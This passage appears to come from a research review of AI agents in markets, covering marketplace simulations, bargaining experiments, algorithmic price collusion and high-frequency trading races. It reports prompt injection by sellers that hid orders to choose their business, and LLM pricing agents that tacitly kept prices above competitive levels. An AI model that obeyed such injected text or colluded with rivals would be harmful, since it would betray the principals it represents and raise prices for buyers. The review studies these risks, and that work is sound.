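A market can capture nearly all the surplus and still treat similar traders very differently. Gjerstad and Shachat show that prices in the random traders' market never settled. Within a trading period, prices typically had a standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 when people traded. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the random traders' market to a wheat exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract and the next pays $371. A slightly smarter program, which used past offers to estimate the chance that a new one would succeed, reduced the standard deviation to 1.74. So traders need some ability to learn, though not much, for similar buyers to pay similar prices.

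Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that random traders' average price can also be well away from the competitive level when supply and demand are lopsided, which leaves one side with less than its competitive share. Ladley reports that the gap between each trader's profit and what it would have earned at the competitive price tended to shrink from day to day in markets of human traders, but not in markets of random traders.

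Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's efficiency came mostly from its rules, not its traders. Gjerstad and Shachat object that one of those rules, against trading at a loss, actually depended on the random traders' own judgement. A market can't stop buyers from bidding more than an item is worth to them, because its organisers don't know that value. Some language-model agents can't be relied on to refuse loss-making deals, including the weaker ones that overspent or sold below cost in the experiments described earlier.

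The result also depends on Gode and Sunder's rule of deleting all remaining offers after every sale so everyone could try again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 random traders with and without this rule. Efficiency was 91% with it, but only 50% when each trader made a single offer that stayed in place until the end.

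The structure of a market can also determine whether better traders benefit from their skill. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) mixed people with simple adaptive programs in double auctions. The programs outperformed the people only in balanced markets, which had equal numbers of human and program buyers and sellers.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

A car buyer's agent has to find dealers, ask them questions, and choose among their replies, because there is no public auction to join. At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Customers' agents looked for Mexican food or a building contractor, and each business's agent answered questions and proposed orders. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

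Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers measured the customer's gain as

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. For example, a meal that costs $20 on average is worth $40 to the customer, who gains $22 by paying $18 for it. If the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating, the customer loses the whole $18.

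The researchers then added up all the customers' gains. This total leaves out the businesses, so it rises when a price falls, even though the business loses the same amount. It shows whether competition helped the customers, but not whether a deal was fair to both sides.

When the customer's agent automatically got the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. Totals were lower in a more realistic version, where agents wrote their own search queries and received results in pages of ten. The leading models still did better than someone who chose the cheapest place with the right menu and ignored the other requirements.

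When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't get better outcomes. Easier search therefore improves a buyer's alternatives only if the agent can use what it finds.

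### The first offer usually wins

One likely reason for these losses is that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. According to the paper's abstract, this made answering first 10 to 30 times as valuable as quality, but the bias was sometimes smaller. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, a ratio of 4.5 to one.

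Taking the first offer costs the buyer nothing if all the offers are identical, but it can be expensive when they differ. Suppose one dealer asks for $20,500 within two seconds, and two others offer $19,300 and $18,900 a few minutes later. An agent that takes the first offer within its limit pays $1,600 more than one that waits for all three. If the fast dealer notices this habit, it can ask for nearly the agent's full $22,000 limit, because the agent will accept before the rival offers arrive. The buyer is then in a two-party deal, represented by an agent that doesn't haggle. Bansal and colleagues warn that if agents buy this way, businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

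The platform that runs the search could profit from the same habit. A platform that chooses which dealer hears from the buyer first largely decides who makes the sale. If going first lets a dealer charge $1,600 more, the platform could sell that position for almost $1,600. The buyer would still pay $20,500, but most of the extra $1,600 would go to the platform.

The leading models chose about equally among three identical businesses, regardless of their order in the list of results, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. Leaving a business out of the results could matter even more than its position, since most agents contact so few businesses.

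A buyer's agent could avoid much of this problem by waiting for a fixed time and then comparing all the offers. Sunder reports that auctions can similarly waste less value if they collect offers before matching them, though prices then adjust more slowly. Models newer than those in Microsoft's tests may already wait longer, but their users would find this hard to check because they never see the offers that would have arrived later. Comparing offers won't help if the sellers' agents have all learned to keep their prices high.

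### False claims and hidden instructions

Competition also gives sellers a reason to mislead agents. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses write descriptions with invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others tried *prompt injection*, hiding text that looks like an instruction to the agent, such as an order to choose this restaurant whatever else is available.

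Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful prompt injections. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection. Fake awards and reviews also misled the open models.

A market doesn't remove the disadvantage of having a weaker agent. Project Deal was a market with dozens of possible trading partners, but buyers with the weaker model still paid more for the same items. More sellers give a good agent more offers to choose from, but they also make it more likely that a gullible agent will encounter a dishonest seller.

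### Who trades best?

Agents could also help by proposing deals that people would not have thought of. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied this with a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips in each of two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Other chips have random values between 10 cents and $1 that differ for each player, and players know only their own values. Players take turns proposing swaps, three times each. If both of the other players accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade.

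The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three. They then replayed the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of *Bayesian agents*. These last were programs written specially for the game. They kept track of what the chips might be worth to the others, ruled out values that conflicted with what the others accepted or refused, and proposed the swap with the highest

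expected gain = own gain if accepted × chance of acceptance

The Bayesian agents realised 74% to 80% of the possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o agents both realised 54% to 69%, and Gemini agents 42% to 45%.

People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair but can prevent trades that would benefit both players. Suppose a blue chip is worth 60 cents to its owner and 90 cents to another player, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. The owner would lose 10 cents by swapping one blue chip for one green chip, but each player would gain 30 cents if they swapped two blue chips for three green ones.

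GPT-4o agents reached about the same total as people but traded differently. They often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and other Bayesian agents often refused. Qian and colleagues never let different types of trader play each other, so we don't know how much the Bayesian agents would have taken from the more generous GPT-4o agents. The language models they tested were also from 2024.

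### Did people gain from other people's agents?

*Choose Your Agent* used the same kind of game to test what happens when people can get help from an AI. The 243 participants played three games each in groups of three, with a different kind of help in each game. An "advisor" suggested a move, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" made the move without asking for approval. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Everyone in a group was offered the same kind of help and chose each turn whether to use it, without the other players knowing.

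The researchers compared the results with those of earlier groups that had no AI. These are the average shares of the possible surplus:

| Help available | Whole group | Each player who wrote all their own proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 17.9% |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 16.2% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 19.1% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 21.8% |

Groups did best when they could delegate. In these games, though, players who never delegated a proposal got 21.8% of the possible surplus, while those who did got 20.1% (last column).

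An earlier version of the paper calculated how much of the improvement went to each group. Players who delegated gained 2.2 percentage points over the earlier groups, and those who didn't gained 3.9 points. The paper's figures imply that about 65% of players delegated at least one proposal, so the average gain was

0.65 × 2.2 + 0.35 × 3.9 ≈ 2.8 points

About half of the total gain went to people who hadn't delegated. The researchers attribute this to the delegate, which proposed larger and less even swaps that were good for both sides, so other players received better offers. People filtered out many of these swaps when they had more control. Players changed almost 30% of the advisor's proposals before sending them, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Even so, 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor if they played again, and only 19% chose the delegate.

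This is the best evidence so far that agents can help people who don't use them, but it is weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gains for the groups and for the non-delegators could both be due to chance. The comparison groups also came from an earlier study, so something besides the use of agents may have changed in between.

A bigger problem is that participants chose whether to delegate. Good bargainers may have preferred to write their own proposals and would have done well anyway. The later version of *Choose Your Agent* raises this possibility and gives a reason to take it seriously. AI proposals also led to many valuable trades in the advisor games, but players there who wrote their own proposals did slightly worse than the earlier groups. On the other hand, trades that people proposed themselves created 13% to 16% more value in the delegate games than in the other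 two. The people who proposed them may have learned from the delegate's offers, or they may already have been better traders.

Even the non-delegators had an agent available and could still use it to answer other players' offers. A better test would randomly give agents to some players and not to others. Players would also need to know when they were dealing with an AI, since they might trust its offers less.

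Even if the benefit is real, it came from trades that created more value, and a lower price for a car doesn't create any. People without agents might still gain if the dealer charges everyone the same price, because customers whose agents compare offers would push that price down. But a dealer who can tell which customers have an agent could lower the price only for those customers.

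## Can agents settle on prices that harm their principals or others?

Collecting offers from several dealers saves a buyer money only if the dealers undercut one another, and the dealers' agents may learn not to undercut. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. It hurts every buyer in the market, however well the buyer's own agent bargains.

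Agents could also do harm within a single deal. The buyer's and dealer's agents might put reaching agreement, or each other, ahead of the people they represent. Or they might serve both people well but harm someone outside the deal. Most of the research, however, is about collusion between sellers.

### How trial and error leads to high prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies simple pricing programs competing in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, each firm's program chooses one of 15 prices at the same time as the other, and the cheaper firm gets more of the customers. The programs start with no information about the market, can't communicate, and have no instructions to cooperate.

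They learn by a method called *Q-learning*. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge, given what both firms charged in the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, so the table holds 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updates one of them:

new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (profit now + d × best score available next period)

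Here a sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and d, which the researchers set at 0.95, sets how much future profits count relative to current ones. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly pick the price with the highest score.

To measure collusion, the researchers compared the firms' profits with two extremes:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

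Competitive profit is what a firm earns when each firm sets its best price for a single period, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what it would earn if one owner set both prices. If two car dealers would each earn $10,000 a month under competition and $20,000 under a single owner, but each actually earns $18,500, their index is 85%. The programs reached about 85% in the version Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, and between 70% and 90% under other learning settings.

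High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program might not have learned that a lower price earns more. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first lost more from this punishment than it had gained from the cut.

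The programs priced much more competitively when punishment couldn't work. The index fell to 16% at a patience of 0.35, and it was also low when the programs had no memory of previous prices. Adding competitors lowered the index less, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Germany's price-disclosure rules gave that software access to every rival's prices.

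The researchers had no list of the stations that used the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four things changed within four weeks: how often it changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. About a fifth of stations met this test. Stations that buy the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted.

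In a shorter article with the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. A margin is what a station earns above its costs, so a station that used to make 10 cents a litre would make 11.5. Stations without local competitors had no such rise, which suggests that the software weakened competition and didn't just help stations predict demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. Those stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

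An earlier working paper by Assad put the average rise at 9%, and at 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software. Because the estimates differ, the size of the rise is less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers also couldn't tell which software each station used or whether any company intended the result.

### Language models get there faster

The programs in the Q-learning experiment took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down in a typical setup, which gives sceptics a good objection. At one price change a day, that would take more than 2,300 years. However, the programs started raising prices much earlier, and a firm could train one in a simulation first. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the index dropped from 85% to about 20%, but it then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the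 original training took.

LLMs start with a lot of knowledge about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales from the previous 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

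The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. To one, the researchers added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability", and to the other, that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the line about profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price of 1.92. With the line about undercutting, the average price was 1.69, and the average profit works out to an index of about 55%.

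Agents with the profitability instruction didn't need to be told that lower prices sell more. They said so all 20 times Fish and colleagues asked. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. Agents with the profitability instruction wrote more notes about keeping prices steady, while the others wrote more about undercutting.

To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small, but each is the effect of a single sentence on one period's price.

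The agents' actual retaliation was mild. In the period after a rival cut its price by a dollar, an agent's price was about 10 cents lower with the profitability instruction and about 2 cents lower with the other instruction. A response that small would hardly deter a rational competitor, so the agents' caution about price wars may have done more than retaliation to keep prices high.

A dealer could therefore raise prices across a market without meaning to. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

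The effect has weakened in newer models but hasn't gone away. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level, and the index was about 43%.

Buyers' agents can collude too. In the same paper, two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. Competition should push the price up to the item's full value, and it did so almost exactly when the agents were told that higher bids win more often. When they were told that lower bids mean lower payments, the two together kept about 23% of the value at the seller's expense.

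### What collusion does to a two-party bargain

Suppose a buyer is negotiating with one dealer over the usual car, with limits of $18,000 and $22,000. Other dealers sell identical cars for $19,000 when they compete and $21,000 when their agents all hold out. The buyer's fallback is to buy from one of them. These are the prices that two equally skilled, equally patient agents would reach under the two theories of outside options described earlier:

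| How the rival offer counts | Rivals charge $19,000 | Rivals charge $21,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As the buyer's position if talks fail | $18,500 | $19,500 |
| Only if the threat to leave is credible | $19,000 | $20,000 |

Either way, collusion among the other dealers costs this buyer $1,000, even though this dealer's agent has done nothing different.

The dealer's alternatives improve as well. If the next customer also has nowhere cheaper to go, the dealer might expect to get $20,500 by waiting. The two agents can then bargain only between $20,500 and $21,000. If they settle at $20,750, they split the remaining $500 evenly, but the buyer gets only 31% of the original $4,000. A fairness test based only on how the agents split the $500 would miss this harm.

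Some buyers would drop out. For example, someone willing to pay $20,000 would go without a car that a dealer could profitably sell for $18,000. The buyer would lose $2,000 of value, and no dealer would gain it.

### How easily does collusion break down?

The sceptics' other argument is that collusion depends on a simple market with a few similar sellers. Two recent experiments with LLM agents partly support them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The wording of the instructions still made a clear difference. But with the profitability instruction, only 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting instruction, the average price was below the competitive level, so the original finding for that instruction didn't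 replicate.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made the sellers less alike. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
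| One LLM agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data cut the excess by more than half, and having five sellers almost eliminated it. But a difference in model size barely reduced it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Buyers might therefore not benefit when one dealer's agent is more capable than another's.

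The two experiments with LLMs gave conflicting results on whether less patient agents set lower prices. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two short-sighted agents priced competitively. Fish and colleagues told agents with the undercutting instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, but prices stayed the same and the agents mentioned price wars more often. A short, explicit planning horizon may lower prices when a general preference for early profits doesn't, but the experiments also used different models.

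The result on data matters most for haggling. Petrol stations post their prices, so a rival's software detects a cut at once. A car dealer can advertise $21,000 and quietly accept $19,500, and the other dealers won't know whom to punish. That secrecy should make collusion harder. But a buyer's agent that shows one dealer's offer to twenty others to seek a better price also reveals who is undercutting them.

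A shared software provider can also supply the missing information. Clark and Ershov describe a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which rival firms send their data to the same pricing company, which coordinates them. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits in the United States accusing RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords, of helping them coordinate on higher rents.

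Better information can also work against collusion. Fisher (2025) cites theoretical models in which a firm with accurate forecasts is tempted to undercut its rivals when it expects high demand. Some evidence suggests that rents set by algorithms fall faster in a downturn.

### What one independent seller can do

Many sellers will continue to set prices themselves. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proves how much difference it can make when one seller replaces its AI agent with a person. In the paper's model, N sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce, prices range from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Before the replacement, the AI agents have settled on strategies such that no agent would gain by changing its own, and these strategies can keep the price at 1.

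The person follows a "no-regret" strategy, which means that over time they earn about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned them. If the person takes over for the seller with the lowest profit, the argument has three steps:

1. The sellers' profits add up to at most 1, so the lowest is at most 1/N. The agents' strategies were already the best available, so the person can't earn more than that either.
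2. A fixed price p would have earned p times the chance that every rival charged more. The person has no regret, so this is at most 1/N, and the chance is at most 1/(N × p).
3. Adding up those chances over all prices from 0 to 1 gives the average of the lowest rival price. It is at most (1 + ln N)/N, where ln is the natural logarithm.

With two sellers, the price could still be 85% of its former level. With ten it can be at most 33%, and with a hundred about 6%. Collina and colleagues show that the result is similar for any seller whose profit is no higher than the median. If several people set prices independently, the limit depends on how many of them there are. With three, the price can be at most 41%, and with five at most 9%, whatever the agents do.

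This fits the German finding that margins in small markets rose only when every station adopted the software. But the proof assumes that the agents keep to strategies they chose before the person arrived. If they can adapt to the person, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are, because the agents no longer have to carry out threats that would lower the price. LLM agents that revise their plans every period, as Fish and colleagues' did, seem closer to this case. The most profitable seller may also be unable to bring prices down by switching to a person.

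The sceptics are right that collusion is fragile in markets with many different sellers, but local markets often aren't like that. A buyer who needs a particular model of car within an hour's drive may find only two or three dealers, and those dealers may all buy their software from the same company.

### When one company supplies both agents

A company that provides agents to both buyers and dealers has its own interest in their negotiations. Suppose it earns 2% of every sale. It gets $400 on a $20,000 car, and raising the price by $1,000 would bring it only another $20, but it gets nothing if the talks fail. It therefore gains most from agents that close deals, even when the buyer or the dealer would do better to walk away.

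The company also has a reason to please the dealer, who uses it far more often than any household does. If the buyer's agent bargained slightly less hard to keep the dealer from switching to a competitor, buyers might not notice. Project Deal participants with weaker agents showed no clear sign of noticing.

Such a company might also have both sides' price limits, because each principal has confided its limit to its own agent. If the dealer's agent learned the most the buyer would pay, it could hold out for nearly that much, however well the buyer's agent bargained.

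It could soon be common for one company to run the agents on both sides of a deal. If a buyer and a seller on Facebook Marketplace both use Muse, Meta runs both agents as well as the marketplace. Anthropic supplied both sides' agents in Project Deal, but an experiment among its employees can't show how a company would behave if it earned commissions on the deals.

Copies of the same model might also favour each other without anyone intending it. Liang and Xu's negotiations between three companies' leading models allow a rough check. If sellers favoured copies of themselves, a buyer should have done unusually well against a seller running on the same model. GPT-5.2 sellers gave GPT-5.2 buyers less than they gave the other two models' buyers. Qwen3-Max sellers were most generous to Qwen3-Max buyers, but so were the other companies' sellers. These results show no sign of favouritism. But prices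 wouldn't reveal it if both agents made extra concessions, because the concessions would cancel out. A direct test would run the same negotiation twice and change only what the agents are told about the model on the other side.

The evidence is clearer that agents sometimes put other people ahead of their principals, as with the lower-ranked books in Project Swap and GPT-4.1's sales at a loss. Loyalty between copies of the same model isn't needed to explain either case, since an agent that is too considerate or too eager to agree will make the same mistake with anyone.

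An agent service that bargains with the same dealer every day can also trade favours, accepting a high price on Monday's car in return for a low one on Tuesday's. Its customers may do better on average, but Monday's buyer pays extra so that another customer can pay less.

### When someone outside the deal pays

Two loyal agents can reach an even split that harms a third party. For example, the buyer's and dealer's agents could agree on $20,000 but report $15,000 to the tax office. At a sales tax of 7%, the buyer and the dealer would each gain $175, and the public would lose $350 in tax.

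A legal deal can also harm people outside it. In Krier's factory example, the residents' agents might accept a generous payment for smoke that mostly drifts over the next town, where nobody had an agent in the talks.

The usual measures of a good deal count only the two parties' gains, so they miss harm to anyone else. If a contract gives each side $2,000 and costs a neighbour $5,000, the buyer share is 50% and efficiency is 100%, despite a net loss of $1,000 across all three. Training agents on the sum of both sides' gains would encourage deals like this one, and so would a duty of loyalty that covers only the principal.

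The experiments on haggling and supply contracts can't show how often agents would accept a deal that helps both parties but hurts an outsider. When two agents bargain over a bag of rice, nobody else gains or loses. To find out, researchers would have to add a term that harms an outsider and benefits both parties, then count how often the agents agree to it. The answer would matter more if negotiation became easier, because agents could strike many small deals that nobody would have bothered to negotiate before, and few of the people affected would know they had anything to object to.

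## What happened when both sides of financial trades bought faster machines?

Stock exchanges have the longest record of machines acting for both sides of a deal. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that high-frequency trading firms had taken over most price quoting by the late 2000s. Their programs send and cancel orders within millionths of a second, and other firms' programs decide whether to trade at the quoted prices. Trading became cheaper for ordinary investors, but the firms had to keep spending heavily to match their competitors' speed.

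### How a stale quote starts a race

A *market maker* is a firm that offers to buy a share at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap, called the spread, pays the firm for always being ready to trade. Its offers stay open until someone accepts them or the firm cancels them, so news can make them out of date. Traders call an out-of-date offer a *stale quote*, and it starts a race like this:

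1. A market maker in London offers to sell a share for £10.00.
2. Share prices jump in Chicago, and the London share is now worth £10.03.
3. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer. Other firms' computers have seen the same jump, and they send orders to buy at £10.00.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the cancellation is first, nothing happens. If a buy order is first, its sender gains 3 pence and the market maker loses 3 pence.

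Economists call this *latency arbitrage*, where latency is the delay before a message arrives. Nobody in the example has secret information or a better estimate of what the share is worth. But if five firms are equally fast and one of them owns the offer, there is an 80% chance that one of the other four will reach it first. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) use this reasoning in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* to explain why equal speed doesn't protect the market maker. Market makers charge a wider spread to cover these losses, which raises trading costs even for investors who never race.

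### Why faster machines didn't shrink the prize

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that the exchange's rules create the reward for being fastest. An exchange that handles orders one at a time has to put somebody first, even if everyone reacts to the news at the same instant. They studied a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price of one moved, the other's price briefly lagged, and a fast trader could profit from the difference.

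In 2005 the median opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second. By 2011 it lasted 7 thousandths, but the profit from each opportunity had stayed about the same, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Budish and colleagues put the value of this one trade at about $75 million a year. If a jump in the futures price makes the fund's quote 3 cents too cheap, the gap is 3 cents whether it lasts a tenth of a second or a hundredth, so a faster machine affects only who collects the money.

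A trading firm would still be foolish to stop buying faster machines. Aldridge describes this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by competing but both would do better if neither did. A firm that invests while its rival stays slow can profit by trading against the rival's quotes before the rival updates them. If the rival invests, the firm must invest too or lose money on its own quotes. Both firms therefore pay for speed without gaining an advantage over each other.

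Budish and colleagues propose the *frequent batch auction*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. If one firm is a thousandth of a second faster than another, its lead matters only when news arrives in the last moments before an auction, which happens about 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the market maker's cancellation also arrives before the auction. If a stale offer does remain and several buyers try to take it in the same batch, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price from £10.00 towards £10.03 and returns most of the 3 pence to the market maker.

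### One race a minute in London

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they can't show how common these races are. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used data that Britain's financial regulator had requested from the London Stock Exchange. The data included all 2.2 billion messages about 350 large companies' shares over 43 trading days in 2015, including every attempt to buy, sell or cancel that came too late.

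Each of the hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races made up about a fifth of all trading in the companies' shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's and won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

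The average race was worth only about £2, but NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary of the study, counts about 71,000 races a day across the 350 companies. In about a fifth of races, the winners were losing money a second later. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They were much more likely to take other firms' stale quotes than to have their own taken, so money flowed to them from the rest of the market.

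Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points, or 0.005% of the value traded. For someone buying £10,000 of shares, that is about 50 pence. They conclude that households saving for retirement needn't worry about this cost, but that it matters to large funds. Without the races, the cost of trading would fall by about 17%.

They also estimate that the prize is worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. This figure is much less certain because it applies British results to other countries. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It is the amount firms were racing to win, not the amount they spent on cables, microwave links and engineers, so some of it was profit if the winners spent less than they won.

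Newer data haven't replaced these results. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange, had only public data, which don't include failed orders.

### Did ordinary investors gain?

Computerised trading as a whole has probably saved investors far more than the races cost them. Aldridge cites a 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, which found that computerised trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Speed itself can help, because a market maker that updates its quotes quickly takes less risk and may offer better prices. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) attributes this argument to Jovanovic and Menkveld, and treats the overall welfare effect of very fast trading as unsettled in theory.

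The timing of the fall in trading costs suggests that cutting the last few millionths of a second saved little. Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. Since then, the firms have gone from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and even billionths.

Taiwan provides the best real-market test of batch auctions. In March 2020 its stock exchange switched from an auction every five seconds to continuous trading, the opposite of what Budish and colleagues recommend. Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with Korean ones. After the switch, market makers lost more to better-timed orders, and trading became more expensive overall. The rise was concentrated in heavily traded stocks. In the least traded third, other savings offset it.

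Other studies of the same switch are more favourable to continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports narrower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer at the quoted prices, though Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in the answer. Aldridge describes a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang that found better liquidity and more accurate prices for small and medium-sized companies. But it also found that faster traders got more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

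Measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Taiwan had no continuous quotes during the auction years, so Indriawan and colleagues had to estimate a spread from the orders left over after each auction. The switch to continuous trading also coincided with the start of the pandemic, and the comparison with Korea may not fully correct for that. Taiwan's auctions were also five seconds apart, compared with a tenth of a second in Budish and colleagues' example, so they caused longer delays than the proposal would.

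Aldridge's survey gives delay as the main objection to batching. No trade can happen between auctions, so news takes longer to reach prices, and people in a hurry have to wait. In the model from *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction* (2025), batch auctions make trading easier but prices more volatile, and high-frequency trading does more good than harm overall.

Slowing everyone down has drawbacks too. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) reports that a deliberate delay on the American exchange Amex reduced the paper's two measures of such trading by 2.8% and 4.6%. It also cites Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam, who found wider spreads after the delay, possibly because market makers couldn't update their quotes as quickly. In China, *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) found no detectable change in spreads over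 24 episodes in which information became more timely, but this evidence is weaker because spreads had already been moving differently before those episodes began.

Jagannathan (2022) writes in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* that frequent batch auctions "have not caught on". Indriawan and colleagues suggest one reason is that exchanges earn more when more shares change hands, and races add to that volume. Volume rose in Taiwan after the switch. An exchange that ended the races could therefore lose revenue, even if it saved investors money.

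### When bargaining becomes a spending contest

A dealer and a car buyer could face the same problem as the trading firms, with better agents in place of faster machines. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such contests in 1980. Suppose the two sides are certain to make a deal, and the $4,000 surplus on the used car goes to each in proportion to its effort. Effort here means anything that makes an agent bargain better, such as a stronger model, more computing time or more testing of its instructions. If the buyer puts in x and the dealer y,

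buyer share = x / (x + y)

If a unit of effort costs each side $1, we can find what they spend in three steps:

1. After paying for the effort, the buyer's gain is 4,000 × x/(x + y) − x.
2. The buyer should keep spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when 4,000 × y/(x + y)² = 1. For the dealer, the condition is 4,000 × x/(x + y)² = 1.
3. Both conditions can hold only if x equals y, and then each side spends $1,000.

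The car sells for $20,000, an equal split, but the two sides have spent half the surplus to reach that price. If each had spent $100, the price would have been the same and each would have been $900 better off. But they can't easily stay at $100. If the dealer spends that little, the buyer does best by spending about $530, which raises the buyer's net gain from $1,900 to about $2,835. The dealer then has to spend more too.

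Now suppose effort costs the buyer three times as much as it costs the dealer:

| | Equal costs | Buyer's effort costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's spending | $1,000 | $750 |
| Dealer's spending | $1,000 | $750 |
| Price of the car | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Buyer share | 50% | 25% |
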